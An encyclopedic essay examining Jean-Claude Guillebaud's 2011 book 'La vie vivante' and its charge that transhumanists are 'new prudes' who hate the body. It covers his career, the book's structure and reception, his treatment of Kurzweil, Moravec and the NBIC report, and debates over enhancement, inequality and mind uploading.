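# Jean-Claude Guillebaud's "La vie vivante" (2011) and its charge that transhumanism is a new prudishness about the body

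## The author, the book and its reception

*La vie vivante: contre les nouveaux pudibonds* ("Living Life: Against the New Prudes") is an essay by the French journalist Jean-Claude Guillebaud (1944–2025), published in Paris by Les Arènes in 2011. It criticizes people who hope to use technology to enhance the human body, replace it or leave it altogether. Guillebaud thinks these people, who consider themselves free and modern, are prudes whose plans hide a hatred of the flesh. He defends life in a body that ages and dies. The subtitle refers to this dispute, though the dispute takes up less of the book than that suggests.

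Most of the people he has in mind belong to transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death. A posthuman is a being so altered by technology that it would no longer count as human. A cyborg is part organism and part machine. In a 1985 essay, the American scholar Donna Haraway also used the cyborg to question fixed boundaries such as the one between human and machine. Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Guillebaud (2017), in *Techno-prophètes ou savants fous ?*, describes it as moving thoughts, memories and culture onto a hard disk to have the whole human being without the "burden" of the body.

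In the same article, Guillebaud gives a less neutral definition of transhumanism than the one above. He calls it an ideology that proposes to give up the human condition, with its imperfections, limits and fragilities. Yet he also quotes a 2002 declaration in which members of the World Transhumanist Association looked forward to rejuvenation, greater intelligence, control over one's own psychological state and the end of suffering. Giving up being human is not on that list. Guillebaud concludes that these goals amount to it, and he builds that conclusion into his definition.

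Guillebaud also uses "transhumanism" and "posthumanism" interchangeably. In the extracts from the book that the Catholic weekly *La Vie* printed in March 2011, Guillebaud (2011) writes of "transhumanism (or posthumanism)", and he does so again in 2017. People have never settled on whether the terms differ, as Institut Diderot (2023), a French think tank, remarked in introducing a lecture on the subject. The lecturer sensibly proposed that transhumanism begins as soon as someone augments the human, while posthumanism is the hope that enough augmentation will end in another species, or in something other than life, that replaces us. By that distinction, a person who wants thirty more healthy years is a transhumanist but may not want a successor species. Guillebaud's usage groups this person with those who do.

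### A reporter who turned to essays

Guillebaud, born in Algiers, meant to teach law. He paid for his studies by working for the Bordeaux daily *Sud Ouest*, which sent him in 1968, at twenty-four, to cover the war in Biafra, the region that had seceded from Nigeria. He then spent almost fifteen years reporting on wars and famines for *Le Monde*, and in 1972 he won the Prix Albert-Londres, the best-known French award for reporters. He described those years in a 2007 lecture, which two listeners wrote up in the Diocèse de Bourges' *Peut-on vivre sans croyances ?* (2007). He told the audience that seeing so much suffering had, oddly, kept him from becoming cynical. He used the term "Roissy syndrome", after the Paris airport, for the experience of flying home to a country where people grumbled over trifles and noticed nothing.

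Guillebaud left his job as a newspaper reporter because, as he told the paper's director, he needed to think. A reporter, he said, is always in the field and collects questions he cannot answer. The war in Lebanon had left him wondering how such savagery could come out of a cultivated society. From 1983 to 1995 he edited books in the human sciences at Éditions du Seuil, and by his own account this reading brought him back to religion. The philosopher Michel Serres encouraged him to write across the disciplines, telling him that a man who came from journalism, "that is to say from nowhere", could hunt without a licence. By 2007 he had written seven large books on what he called the disarray of the present.

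In *La vie vivante*, Guillebaud draws on many fields. The magazine *La Vie* commended him for bringing scattered facts together, as a good reporter does, but a reader who knows one of those fields well will probably find his treatment of it thin.

Alongside his books, Guillebaud wrote about the media for *Le Nouvel Observateur*, which made him one of its main columnists in November 2010, and he had a column in *La Vie* from 2001. In 2007 he published *Comment je suis redevenu chrétien* ("How I Became a Christian Again"). He told the interviewer Vulpillières (2017) that it sold unexpectedly well and that people kept asking where he had found the courage, a question he thought silly when Christians in Syria and Iraq faced persecution. In the same interview he said that a reasonable Christian has a duty to submit faith to critical reason. Guillebaud (2021) wrote in a column that he had been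 trying for twenty years to become a Christian again and disliked people who wore the name like a diploma. His faith was already public when *La vie vivante* appeared in 2011, in the middle of those twenty years, so it is unsurprising that the book's last pages are about the incarnation, the Christian doctrine that God became flesh.

### The title and the two books behind it

In ordinary French, *pudibond* is a mocking word for someone who is ridiculously modest about the body. In presenting the extracts, *La Vie* defined prudishness much more broadly, as all the hatreds and fears of the human body. The charge depends on this broader definition, because an engineer who wants to redesign the body may be quite unembarrassed by nakedness.

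"Living life" is as odd a phrase in French as in English. Record, the book's Brazilian publisher, explains it in its synopsis (*Living life*, 2015) as life that rests on a concrete and immediate relation to the body, to time and to other people, and contrasts it with an increasingly digital, quantified and commercial world. Living life is therefore opposed to both the wish to do without a body and the habit of turning everything into figures and prices, and that habit is not specific to transhumanism.

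Guillebaud's interest in prudishness goes back to *La Tyrannie du plaisir* (1998), which won the Renaudot prize for essays and dealt with sexual morality, particularly the place of prohibition in a modern society. On the back cover of the paperback edition, Guillebaud (2007) refused to choose between loud permissiveness and nostalgic moralism, the only two positions he thought the public debate allowed. In one chapter title he asks whether pleasure has become a chore. Another chapter, titled "the true invention of puritanism", comes just after one on Jews and Christians before the flesh. The word "true" implies that puritanism is usually blamed on the wrong source, and the order of the chapters suggests that Guillebaud did not mean to leave the blame with the Bible. The 2011 book makes a similar accusation, finding prudishness among people who are sure they have got rid of it.

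The other half of the argument comes from *Le Principe d'humanité* (2001). According to the summary on his author page at Herder, one of his publishers, Guillebaud argued there that people were being dehumanised by the combination of biotechnology, the habit of explaining everything by economics, and scientism (the belief that science can answer every question). He objected to thinkers such as the philosopher Peter Singer, who give the human species no more importance than others, and to theories that liken the mind to a computer. He also opposed cloning and embryo research, which in his view turn a human being into an object. He warned of a new eugenics and based his case on Greek and, above all, Judeo-Christian ethics.

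In the 2011 extracts, Guillebaud says transhumanists believe that science has erased the lines dividing humans from machines, from animals and from inert matter. He had already defended these three lines ten years earlier. In *La vie vivante* he added a claim about motive, that the people who want to cross them are afraid of having bodies. A motive is harder to establish than a position, and a reader could share all his worries about cloning or eugenics without accepting this claim.

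### Eight chapters and one thread

The contents page of the Brazilian translation, *A Vida Viva* (2015), lists an introduction and eight chapters of nearly equal length. The introduction is titled "Domination: a mutating category", and in one of its subheadings Guillebaud calls domination an Ariadne's thread, after the string that guided Theseus out of the labyrinth. Each chapter traces domination in a different field.

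Chapter 1, on "the immaterial and the new powers", covers digital capitalism: the ambiguous happiness of getting things free, an economy that sells access, the manufacture of consumers, and whatever escapes the algorithms. Chapter 2 sets human rights against the market. One of its subheadings is a goodbye to Philadelphia and a good morning to Marrakesh, evidently referring to the 1944 declaration that gave the International Labour Organization its social aims and the 1994 treaty that founded the World Trade Organization.

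In chapter 3, Guillebaud turns to gender studies and asks "who dominates whom?" He discusses the cyborg as a "double figure", then asks whether the body is merely a "text" written by language and norms. In his last subheading, he answers that the body exists. So he suspects some people in literature departments, as well as engineers, of losing sight of it.

Guillebaud turns to transhumanism proper in chapter 4, "Posthumanity: the great dismantling". The chapter covers the expected merging of several technologies, the singularity (a predicted point at which progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows) and the "technoprophets", his name for thinkers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec who expect technology alone to solve human problems. It ends with the passage "from utopia to business". Chapter 5, "Hatred of the body and new prudes", makes the accusation in the book's subtitle.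 It discusses artificial intelligence and "the human being on a floppy disk", but also pregnancy outside the womb, digital images of the body, the promise of perfect health, the sale of the body and the capture of pleasure by technique. The new prudes are therefore a broader group than the transhumanists, and may include people who have never heard of mind uploading but worry too much about a medical scan.

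In chapter 6 Guillebaud calls the "mad scientist" a misleading figure. He begins with two fictional characters, Dr Mabuse, the criminal mastermind of Fritz Lang's films, and Professor Tournesol (Calculus in English), the absent-minded inventor of the Tintin albums. He then turns to two Soviet scientists, Trofim Lysenko, who set a "proletarian" biology against genetics, and Ilya Ivanov, who tried to cross humans with apes. A later debate suggests why he finds the figure misleading. In *La transition fulgurante* (Giorgini and Guillebaud, 2014), which discusses a book on technical change by Pierre Giorgini, the head of the Catholic University of Lille, Guillebaud complained that large research programmes now serve the return on investment more than knowledge. If money steers science, the figure of the lone madman distracts from the role of funding. Yet Guillebaud did not keep to his own warning,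 since he called the technoprophets crackpots in the same debate, and the title of the 2017 article mentions mad scientists.

The last two chapters offer a way out. Chapter 7 is about "resistance from within", with subheadings on a network of networks, a possible insurrection of consciences, and the diseases of time and of money. Chapter 8, "The flesh of the world", criticises the cult of production and then religion, with subheadings on religious prudishness, the new proprieties of modern India, a sensuality that Islam has repudiated and a Christianity forgetful of itself. Guillebaud closes with the "scandal" of the incarnation.

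Chapters 4 and 5 take up 58 of the edition's 252 pages, a little under a quarter. Including chapter 6 raises the share to only about a third. Guillebaud regarded the technologies as one part of a larger upheaval. In Bourges in 2007 he spoke of three revolutions, economic, digital and genetic, which he said held as many promises as threats. By 2014 he counted five "mutations", having added the decline of Western dominance and the ecological crisis. He criticised Giorgini for describing the technical one as if it stood alone, and said that Giorgini never mentioned power, domination or violence. He also insisted that he was no technosceptic and only wanted to avoid "cyber-beatitude".

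Much of the book's attack on transhumanism is a political complaint about who will gain power over whom. That complaint could be valid even if nobody involved hated the body, so the charge of prudishness needs separate evidence.

### Publication and reception

*La Vie* was the first to publicise the book, on 3 March 2011, with several pages of extracts and a presentation that called the essay courageous, committed and disturbing. This praise counts for little as criticism, since Guillebaud had been a columnist there for ten years. The choice of extracts matters more, because all three of their subheadings come from chapter 4. The magazine's readers therefore read about the singularity, Kurzweil and Moravec, but not Guillebaud's argument for the charge of prudishness, which he makes in chapter 5. The presentation also mentioned a new "domination" presented as progress, but the extracts could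 only hint at the scope of that theme.

Six weeks later, on 15 April, the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, at a Jesuit university in southern Brazil, published a Portuguese translation of the presentation and extracts. Bertrand Brasil, an imprint of the Record group, published Nicolás Campanário's Portuguese translation of the whole book in June 2015. Its subtitle, *Contra as novas dominações* ("against the new dominations"), no longer mentioned prudes. Judging by the contents page, this subtitle is more accurate than the French one, though it drops the book's most original claim. The Brazilian cataloguers filed the book under the philosophy of economics. The edition also lists three earlier titles by Guillebaud in Portuguese, among them *A Tirania do Prazer*, so he already had Brazilian readers, and the translation is not evidence that this book had attracted much attention. No independent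 review of the book is readily accessible in French or Portuguese, so its influence is uncertain.

Guillebaud's 2017 article for an issue of the Quebec review *Relations* on the "obsolete body" repeats a paragraph from the extracts almost word for word. It helps correct an error in the 2011 Portuguese version, which reverses the meaning of one sentence. In the Portuguese, science teaches that man is never a passing aggregate of genes and cells. In the French, it teaches that a human being is never anything more than that, a view Guillebaud attributes to the transhumanists and rejects.

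## What Guillebaud says the technoprophets want

Guillebaud's chapter on posthumanity starts with the idea that a human being is a set of information, codes and interactions. In the 2011 extracts, he calls this idea cybernetic, after the postwar study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Les frontières de l’humain et le posthumain* gives a similar history, in which Norbert Wiener's definition of cybernetics allowed people to picture society as a vast computer, with humans and information-processing machines all acting as relays. Anyone who accepts that picture will struggle to explain why the line between a person and a machine should matter much.

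Guillebaud's main example is Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who, he says, explains cells, organs, families and communities alike by the way their parts connect. Gershenfeld also teaches a course called "How to Make (Almost) Anything". Guillebaud concludes that the concept of man has evaporated, but a course about digital machine tools is weak evidence for such a broad claim. A book reviewed in La Vie des idées (2010) gives the general point better support. Its author saw the old distinctions, such as those between inert and living matter or nature and artifice, collapsing one after another, but she attributed this to technoscience as a whole. If she is right, transhumanists did not cause the collapse, though they welcome it.

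Guillebaud thinks domination becomes possible at this point. If the human being has no nature of its own, others can rework it at will, and the traditional humanism that might have stopped them looks narrow and out of date. This reasoning has a gap, because what people are made of doesn't determine how others may treat them. A doctor can believe that fear depends on brain chemistry and still think it wrong to drug people without their consent. Guillebaud therefore also has to show that somebody with power intends to do the reworking.

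### Convergence and the singularity

Guillebaud looks for that power in Washington. In June 2002 the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Commerce sponsored a 400-page report, with contributions from some fifty researchers, on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. It is known as the NBIC report, after the initials of the four fields. Its central idea was convergence, meaning that progress in each field speeds up the others. Computing had already helped biotechnology advance, and nanotechnology had improved data storage and processors. Researchers now hoped for sharper minds, much longer lives and machines controlled by thought.

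Guillebaud thinks the aim was to abolish boundaries, first between the technologies and then between kinds of reality. The claim about kinds of reality is his own interpretation. The extracts explain the title's "Improving Human Performance" as the improvement of the human species, which would be a far more radical project. By 2017 he was translating the phrase correctly.

His claim that the US government took convergence seriously is better supported. Dounot (2020), in *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme*, an essay very hostile to the movement, notes that the federal nanotechnology programme received 21 billion dollars between 2001 and 2015. In 2013 the programme published another report, which called convergence the "core opportunity" for progress in this century. However, funding nanotechnology does not show that the government wanted anyone to stop being human.

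In the 2017 article, Guillebaud wrongly adds that the NBIC report contained no social, moral or ethical considerations apart from a very vague mention of human welfare and dignity. The report's summary makes the promised gains depend on "proper attention to ethical issues and societal needs", and its recommendations include work on ethical and social effects from the beginning. He could fairly have complained that such sentences are easy to include in a document so enthusiastic about its subject. The error weakens his claim that ethics is foreign to the whole project, but it does not affect his point about money. Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, contributed to the report a year after joining a nanotechnology lobby, the NanoBusiness Alliance.

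The other founding idea is the singularity, which Guillebaud presents through Ray Kurzweil, an American engineer and entrepreneur who invented a program in the 1970s that could read books. Kurzweil argues that technical progress has been exponential and that the rate of acceleration will itself increase, so the twenty-first century would bring at least as much change as the previous 20,000 years. He compares what lies past the singularity to a black hole, which nobody can see into, yet he also expects the whole universe to eventually "wake up" into consciousness. Guillebaud says that forecasting has turned into prophecy here, and he has a point, since Kurzweil describes the last stage of a future he says nobody can see.

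The political danger is that citizens have nothing to deliberate about if the great change is both inevitable and impossible to imagine. Guillebaud adds that Kurzweil rejects any limit imposed in the name of prudence or ethics.

Guillebaud gets several facts about the singularity and its promoters wrong. In his 2014 debate with Giorgini, he said that the NBIC report had given rise to the concept of singularity, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had written about it in 1993, nine years before the report. He also said in the debate that Google had created Singularity University, whereas in 2011 he had mentioned only Google's support. Institut Diderot's *L’avenir du transhumanisme* (2020) names Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis as the founders and gives the date as 2008, a year earlier than Guillebaud does. In the extracts, Guillebaud also describes Kurzweil as director of the Singularity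 Institute for Artificial Intelligence and president of the X Prize Foundation, which awards prizes for innovation. Both titles seem inflated, since Kurzweil was a member of the Singularity Institute's board, not its head, and it was Diamandis who founded and chaired the X Prize Foundation. These errors make Kurzweil's network look larger than it was. Still, Guillebaud was not wrong to think him influential, since Kurzweil became a director of engineering at Google in 2012, after the book came out.

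### The manifesto credited to Kurzweil

Guillebaud makes a more serious mistake about what Kurzweil wants. He quotes a fiery "profession of faith" which he says comes from Kurzweil's latest book. The "we" of the passage want to be the origin of the future, create new species, adopt human clones, sculpt body and mind, devour transgenic feasts, see infrared light, make love in space and live twenty years or two centuries.

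These lines are almost certainly not Kurzweil's, because they match, nearly clause for clause and in the same order, Les Mutants' *Manifeste des Mutants*, a French text with a copyright date of 2003. Guillebaud's version just leaves out a few items, such as terraforming Mars. Les Mutants also used the manifesto to attack the precautionary principle, which they wanted to replace with a "principle of imprecaution". In his talk *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre* (2017), Marc Roux, a leading French transhumanist, describes Les Mutants as about ten people who wrote anonymously for a website between 2002 and 2008. He calls this first French transhumanism radical but marginal.

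So Guillebaud attributed the bravado of a tiny group to a man with connections to Google and NASA. The quotation was his most vivid evidence that someone powerful wants to remake the species without limits. Without it, Guillebaud still has Kurzweil's predictions, but a prediction that humanity as we know it will disappear is weaker evidence of a will to dominate than a list of demands would be.

### Technology in place of politics

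Guillebaud calls this outlook a "substitute utopia". Human beings have been brilliant at technology and much worse at ethics and politics, and after the murderous ideologies of the twentieth century, few people trust a political programme to bring about a better world. Technoprophets offer technology instead, promising that genetically modified crops will end hunger, surveillance cameras will end crime, and artificial wombs will free women. Guillebaud says that people who believe this lose interest in politics, social rights and the slow work of education. He leaves the consequence mostly implicit, but it seems to be that whoever owns the tools then makes the decisions.

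This is the best part of the chapter, and it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's job titles. It also applies well beyond transhumanism, for example to a mayor who buys cameras with no plan to alter anyone's brain. Other critics have reached similar conclusions. Lafontaine, a Montreal sociologist writing in the same 2017 issue of *Relations* as Guillebaud, says that Enlightenment thinkers hoped to perfect whole societies, whereas people now try to perfect the individual body's performance. The philosopher André Gorz (2003), in *… Ou vers une civilisation posthumaine ?*, described science and capital as allies with different goals that had built a technical "megamachine" that makes humanity serve it. Herbrechter (2025), in *Vers la déconstruction du transhumanisme*, described power in the United States as a toxic mixture of neoliberal economics, far-right populism and transhumanist euphoria about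 technology.

Roux replies that enhancement would add to education, law and political action, not replace them. He belongs to the techno-progressives, who want enhancement along with public regulation and social equality. He also rejects the singularity, which in 2017 he called a kind of spiritual eschatology with weak foundations, so Guillebaud's criticism of Kurzweil doesn't apply to him. But in the same talk Roux suggests that human aggression and limited empathy are left over from the Stone Age. Unless neuroscience can improve them, he says, perhaps nothing fundamental will ever change, and moral and religious efforts may be in vain. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs checking. Even so, this hypothesis from the movement's moderate wing is very close to what Guillebaud means by a substitute utopia.

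### Two classes of human

Guillebaud's most concrete fear is inequality. Only a lucky minority would have access to cloning, robotics and genetic engineering, probably for a long time. Everyone else, not only the very poor, would remain human "in the old way", and humanity would be divided into supermen and submen.

To show how little this troubles the technoprophets, Guillebaud cites a 1993 exchange between Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Mark Dery, an American essayist on cyberculture. In his account, Dery asked whether such a division should alarm us. Moravec replied that whatever people do, they will fall away like the second stage of a rocket. He said that nobody today is much bothered by the extinction of the tyrannosaurs, and that the superintelligent robots of the future will see humans as a failed experiment.

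Moravec's reply is chilling, but it doesn't really answer Dery's question. Dery was asking about enhanced and ordinary humans, while Moravec talked about humans and robots, and nothing in his reply suggests that the rich would be spared. This fits what he was writing at the time. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) compares the growth of machine intelligence to the evolution of animals, and expects robots to work for us at first as "literal-minded slaves". According to Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he also imagined post-biological humans with super-minds, whom he called "Exes" and placed in space. That gives Guillebaud's two classes some support, though Moravec's main subject was how machines would succeed humanity.

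By 2014 Guillebaud was describing the exchange differently. In the new version, someone asks Moravec what he would do with the other people if he could produce 1,000 or 100,000 augmented humans, and he replies only that the dinosaurs disappeared too. Moravec now appears to be planning what to do with the unenhanced, whereas in the 2011 version he was predicting, with shocking indifference, what robots would make of us all. An audience that heard only the later version would think he had more or less approved of letting ordinary people die out.

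Moravec also saw a role for law, at least until the robots outgrow us. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, quoted in Elon University's archive of predictions, he said that designing the machines and the corporate laws to control them would be the most important thing humanity ever does. If people did it well, he expected plenty for everyone, "at least for a while". According to another entry in the archive, he did not think humanity would last long once robots had spread through space. In questions drawn up for Moravec in 2026, the American writer Gwern quotes him as having called our displacement by robots "the best thing we could hope for", and asks whether he still believes it. Guillebaud had good reason to be disturbed by Moravec, but he was the wrong person to cite for a claim about unequal enhancement.

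Guillebaud could have cited Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist. In an interview with Inf'OGM, the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre cites Warwick's 2002 remark that nobody will have to be enhanced, but those who refuse will be a subspecies, the "chimpanzees of the future". The remark explicitly makes the two-class prediction and explains how such classes could form without any law or conspiracy, as each person chooses freely and those who refuse can no longer keep up.

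In 2017 Guillebaud left Moravec out and made the argument harsher. He quoted the jurist and psychoanalyst Pierre Legendre, who had told *Le Figaro* in December 2015 that we risk entering a "post-Hitlerian" society. Hitler divided people into supermen and submen. Guillebaud says that if we agree to produce enhanced humans, everyone who stays in the natural state will be a subman by contrast.

The argument combines three claims. The first is that a minority will get enhancement first and keep it for a long time, which cheap or public provision would address. The second is that the enhanced would use their advantage to rule the rest, which laws might or might not prevent. The third, Legendre's comparison, is about enhancement itself. If making one enhanced person turns everybody else into submen, fair distribution doesn't help, because anyone who declined enhancement would still be beneath the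 rest.

That last claim fits badly with Guillebaud's own beliefs. In the same article he recalls the Valladolid debate of 1550–1551, in which the theologian Sepúlveda used Aristotle to argue that the peoples of the New World were close to animals, and the Dominican Las Casas defended them with Saint Paul's words on equality. Guillebaud sides with Las Casas, since for Christians everyone has the same dignity before God. But if dignity doesn't depend on ability, a person with an improved memory has no more of it than anyone else, and the unenhanced are not submen. Others might still treat them as if they were, and there is plenty of historical reason to worry about that. That worry is about power, and the comparison with Hitler adds little to it besides alarm. The Nazis had a doctrine of inferior races and a state to enforce it, whereas a market alone could put unenhanced people in the position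 of Warwick's chimpanzees.

Roux agrees that unequal access is a real risk, because in a very unequal society the powerful will probably be the first to use any new technology. He denies that this is peculiar to transhumanism, and he hopes that biotechnology could one day reduce the physical and cognitive inequalities people are born with. The American sociologist James Hughes argued similarly in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that governments should make enhancement safe and available to all. Dounot quotes a manifesto in which Hughes gives rights to every intelligent "person", human or not, which would at least protect people who remained unenhanced. Guillebaud quotes only the opening article of the *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002). Its second article calls for research into long-term consequences, and its fourth supports enhancement only for those who want it. But as Warwick's remark shows,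 voluntary use may not be enough to prevent a division into two classes.

Many transhumanists are left-wing, which does not fit the image of a party of supermen. According to Roux, surveys of the roughly 2,000 members of the World Transhumanist Association in the 2000s found that over 40 percent were techno-progressives and about 20 percent libertarians. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Ecologisme et transhumanisme*, which is hostile to the movement, complains that greens and vegans are proliferating in it and that the French association's vice-president is an elected Green in Belgium. Dorthe (2019), in *Malédiction des objets absents*, a thesis based on long fieldwork among French transhumanists, observes that critics seldom discuss these activists and instead point vaguely to distant powers such as Silicon Valley. Guillebaud does the same when he refers to "powerful lobbies".

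Guillebaud has a decent defence in Roux's admission that the heads of the big technology companies, who mostly hold the older libertarian version, are the ones making "real" transhumanism. A survey of members is weak evidence of what Google will build. The techno-progressives refute the idea that enhancement must be a project of domination, since they want both enhancement and equality, but they have not shown that their version will win.

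### Letting society choose

In 2014 Guillebaud denied being a technosceptic, which fits this argument because he objects to who makes the decisions. His claim in the same debate that Kurzweil and Moravec are mad fits less well, because the 2011 extracts had warned readers not to underestimate the coherence of such brilliant people, and a few mad people would not require a political response.

When someone in the audience asked whether technology serves man or the other way round, Guillebaud said that society should decide which technologies it wants rather than let technology determine what society we want. He was speaking for the convivialists, a group whose manifesto he had helped to write in 2013 with some fifty researchers from about twenty countries. He accused Giorgini of being willing to let research and development run by itself, as what the French thinker Jacques Ellul called a process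 without a subject. Giorgini replied that he agreed with nearly everything Guillebaud had said and also wanted a fierce denunciation of transhumanism.

Another questioner asked how people could get regulations adopted. Guillebaud named two people who made him optimistic. One was Gaël Giraud, a mathematician who had left investment banking to become a priest and who criticised the financial system with an insider's knowledge. The other was the farmer and writer Pierre Rabhi, known for a fable about a hummingbird that does its part against a forest fire by carrying drops of water. Guillebaud said that if everyone did their part at work, in the neighbourhood and at home, we would remember that we can decide in place of the technosciences and the financiers.

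This is the "resistance from within" of the book's seventh chapter, and it fits Guillebaud's diagnosis in one respect. If the substitute utopia works by persuading people that politics is useless, they have to recover the habit of acting before any law will help. But he was asked about regulation and answered with examples of character. A society that chooses its technologies needs a way to choose, such as a parliament that can refuse a product or an agency that can test it, and his example of the hummingbird includes neither. Roux, the transhumanist, was more specific about regulation, asking for far more safety testing than companies now do before they sell anything new.

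Dery, who had put the question to Moravec, wanted something in between. In *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism*, an interview with Lovink (1996), he attacked the futurism of Gingrich and others for leaving our collective fate to the market, and mocked the hope of escaping the world's problems through technology as "a theology of the ejector seat". He was just as wary of critics who saw cyberculture as nothing but domination. He thought people should argue about the promise of technology in "the noisy, dirty here and now", and admitted that he found some posthuman dreams seductive.

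## The charge of prudishness and hatred of the body

Guillebaud's argument against the "new prudes" is that prudishness means treating the flesh as shameful or burdensome, that transhumanist projects treat it that way, and that transhumanists are therefore prudes, however liberated they believe themselves to be. He never states the argument this plainly, but most of it is in the 2017 article, where he writes of the transhumanists' rejection, even hatred, of the body and of their wish to shed its "burden". He puts "burden" in quotation marks without naming anyone who used the word.

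The phrase "shameful or burdensome" covers two different attitudes to the body, and finding it burdensome is not prudish. A man with bad knees finds his body a burden whenever he climbs the stairs, but he would be a prude for wanting new knees only if he were ashamed of having a body. Almost everyone who lives long enough finds the body burdensome, so Guillebaud needs evidence of shame or disgust.

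Jean-Michel Besnier, a French philosopher whom Guillebaud cites as one of the first in France to take an interest in transhumanism, borrows the idea of "Promethean shame" from the German philosopher Günther Anders in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* (2023). Anders thought people felt inadequate beside the machines they had made. He also recalled a dying man who asked whether someone could preserve him like tinned fruit, or find a spare man to replace him, though the man seems more afraid of dying than ashamed of having a body.

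### The cases in the fifth chapter

Guillebaud's chapter on hatred of the body attacks uploading and five other targets. The other five, named in its headings, are a pregnancy protected from the "entrails", a digitised image of the body as "the new model", perfect health as both "the promise and the sin", the body at auction, and pleasure captured by technique. The 2017 article explains uploading, or the human being on a disk. On pregnancy, the extracts from Guillebaud (2011) contain only a remark about artificial wombs freeing women. The remaining four appear only as headings, without his arguments against them.

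The auction probably concerns surrogacy or the trade in organs, since *La Vie* began its presentation of the book with surrogate mothers. The digitised image could mean medical scans, retouched photographs or both. But a woman who carries a child for money may simply be poor rather than hostile to the body, and a couple who buy a drug to improve their sex life want more from their bodies.

In all six cases, someone treats the body as a thing to correct, manage or sell, whereas Guillebaud holds that the body is the person. This complaint is reasonable, and it fits the organ trade much better than the charge of prudishness does. It also makes the subtitle much less surprising, because people have long made the same complaint about markets and medicine.

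### From a new arm to no body at all

The claim that transhumanist projects treat the flesh as shameful seems to fit some projects much better than others. In his 2014 debate with Guillebaud, Giorgini described a prosthetic arm that its wearer controls directly from the brain and that lets the wearer recognise the shape of whatever the hand is holding. Such an arm restores some of the sense of touch. According to *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, even people who are squeamish about devices under the skin are generally not disgusted by medical implants such as pacemakers.

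Enhancement is a harder case, since nobody needs it to get well. Deprez's *Humain, transhumain*, a 2018 review of a book by the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, mentions the Australian artist Stelarc, who grafted an ear onto his left forearm, and Kevin Warwick, who had a chip put in his arm to open doors from a distance. These changes are odd, but Stelarc is hardly hiding his flesh. The American designer Natasha Vita-More has proposed a prosthesis for the whole body, which she calls "Primo Posthuman". In *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More*, an interview with Mason, Vita-More's husband Max More, one of the movement's founders, defends "morphological freedom", the right to modify ourselves however we choose. A person who uses that right to get a different body still wants a body. Guillebaud may be right about individuals, though, since some people, including some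 cosmetic surgery patients, do change their bodies out of shame.

The wish to keep one's own body for longer is even harder to see as hatred of the body. Deprez distinguishes immortality, which would mean living for ever, from "amortality", which would mean never dying of illness or old age but still being vulnerable to fatal accidents. Hottois regards the desire for amortality as a consequence of the natural desire to stay alive. Guillebaud has serious objections to amortality, but they concern the value of death, and someone could be wrong about that and still be fond of the body.

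In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, Max More answers the claim that transhumanists hate their bodies, and describes their ideal as continual growth with no final state of perfection. In *H+: True Transhumanism*, published by Metanexus, he tells another critic, the philosopher Don Ihde, that most of his objections damage only views that few or no transhumanists hold. More's career makes his reply to the charge of hating the body a little awkward, because he later ran Alcor, an American organisation that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them and lets clients choose to preserve only the head. Anyone who chooses that option must think the rest of the body is replaceable. Freezing only the head is also cheaper, and thinking the body replaceable isn't the same as hating it, but it is the sort of attitude Guillebaud had in mind.

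People want the artificial womb for different reasons. In 2017 doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, hoping to find a way to help the bodies of very premature babies survive. In 1970 the American feminist Shulamith Firestone called pregnancy barbaric and hoped that technology would replace it. Guillebaud could fairly hear some disgust in that word, though her main concern was that women alone bore the pain and burden of pregnancy. His own word, "entrails", presumably translates *entrailles*, the word for Mary's womb in the French Hail Mary. If so, he was contrasting a reverent sense of the word with a squeamish one.

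Besnier goes further and treats all such technology as a refusal of birth. In *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance* (May 2019), he takes birth to stand for everything in us that we did not choose, and says that transhumanists want to replace it with manufacture. He sees the same spirit in medically assisted reproduction. This seems unfair to couples who go through months of injections and examinations to have a child of flesh and blood. Besnier seems uneasy about it too, because when he asks whether we should go back to natural birth without ultrasound scans, he answers "certainly not".

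Uploading is the only one of these projects in which someone might want no body at all, and here Guillebaud can find real contempt. *Transhumanisme et héritage prométhéen* (Crozatier, 2014) opens with a passage from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. In it, hackers regard the body as meat, and the hero, shut out of cyberspace, falls into the prison of his own flesh. Gibson was describing a pose in a work of fiction, not proposing a programme. But Besnier also cites a work of non-fiction, Jean-Michel Truong's *Totalement inhumaine* (2001), and summarises it as a story of evolution in which consciousness gradually gets rid of a cumbersome vessel. If that summary is accurate, the charge fits Truong well.

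### The theory behind the disk

Even so, a person can want to upload their mind without despising the body, because the idea of uploading rests on functionalism, a theory of mind. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes people wince, complain and avoid the same thing next time. If something other than neurons played the same role, it would be pain too. A machine with the same organisation as your brain, down to whatever level of detail matters, would therefore have the same mind.

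Moravec gave a famous illustration of this in 1988. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) turned it into a story for volunteers in a series of experiments. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy the working of each to a computer. The machines then shut down, his body falls limp to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. The story is persuasive because no single replacement seems big enough to end a mind, so it is hard to say when the scientist would have disappeared.

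There are good replies to this argument. Many small losses can add up to a large one. The computer may contain only a copy of the scientist, since if the machines had left his brain running, there would be two of him, each claiming to be the original. A simulated brain may not think, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. The reply that would suit Guillebaud best is that a mind depends on hormones, skin and stomach as well as on neurons. But a functionalist can accept this and conclude that the computer will have to simulate the body too.

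None of this requires a low opinion of the body. Someone who believes that a mind could run on silicon may love swimming and good food, and want to upload only because the alternative is death. People who despise the flesh may also think uploading is impossible, because they believe the soul isn't a pattern of any kind.

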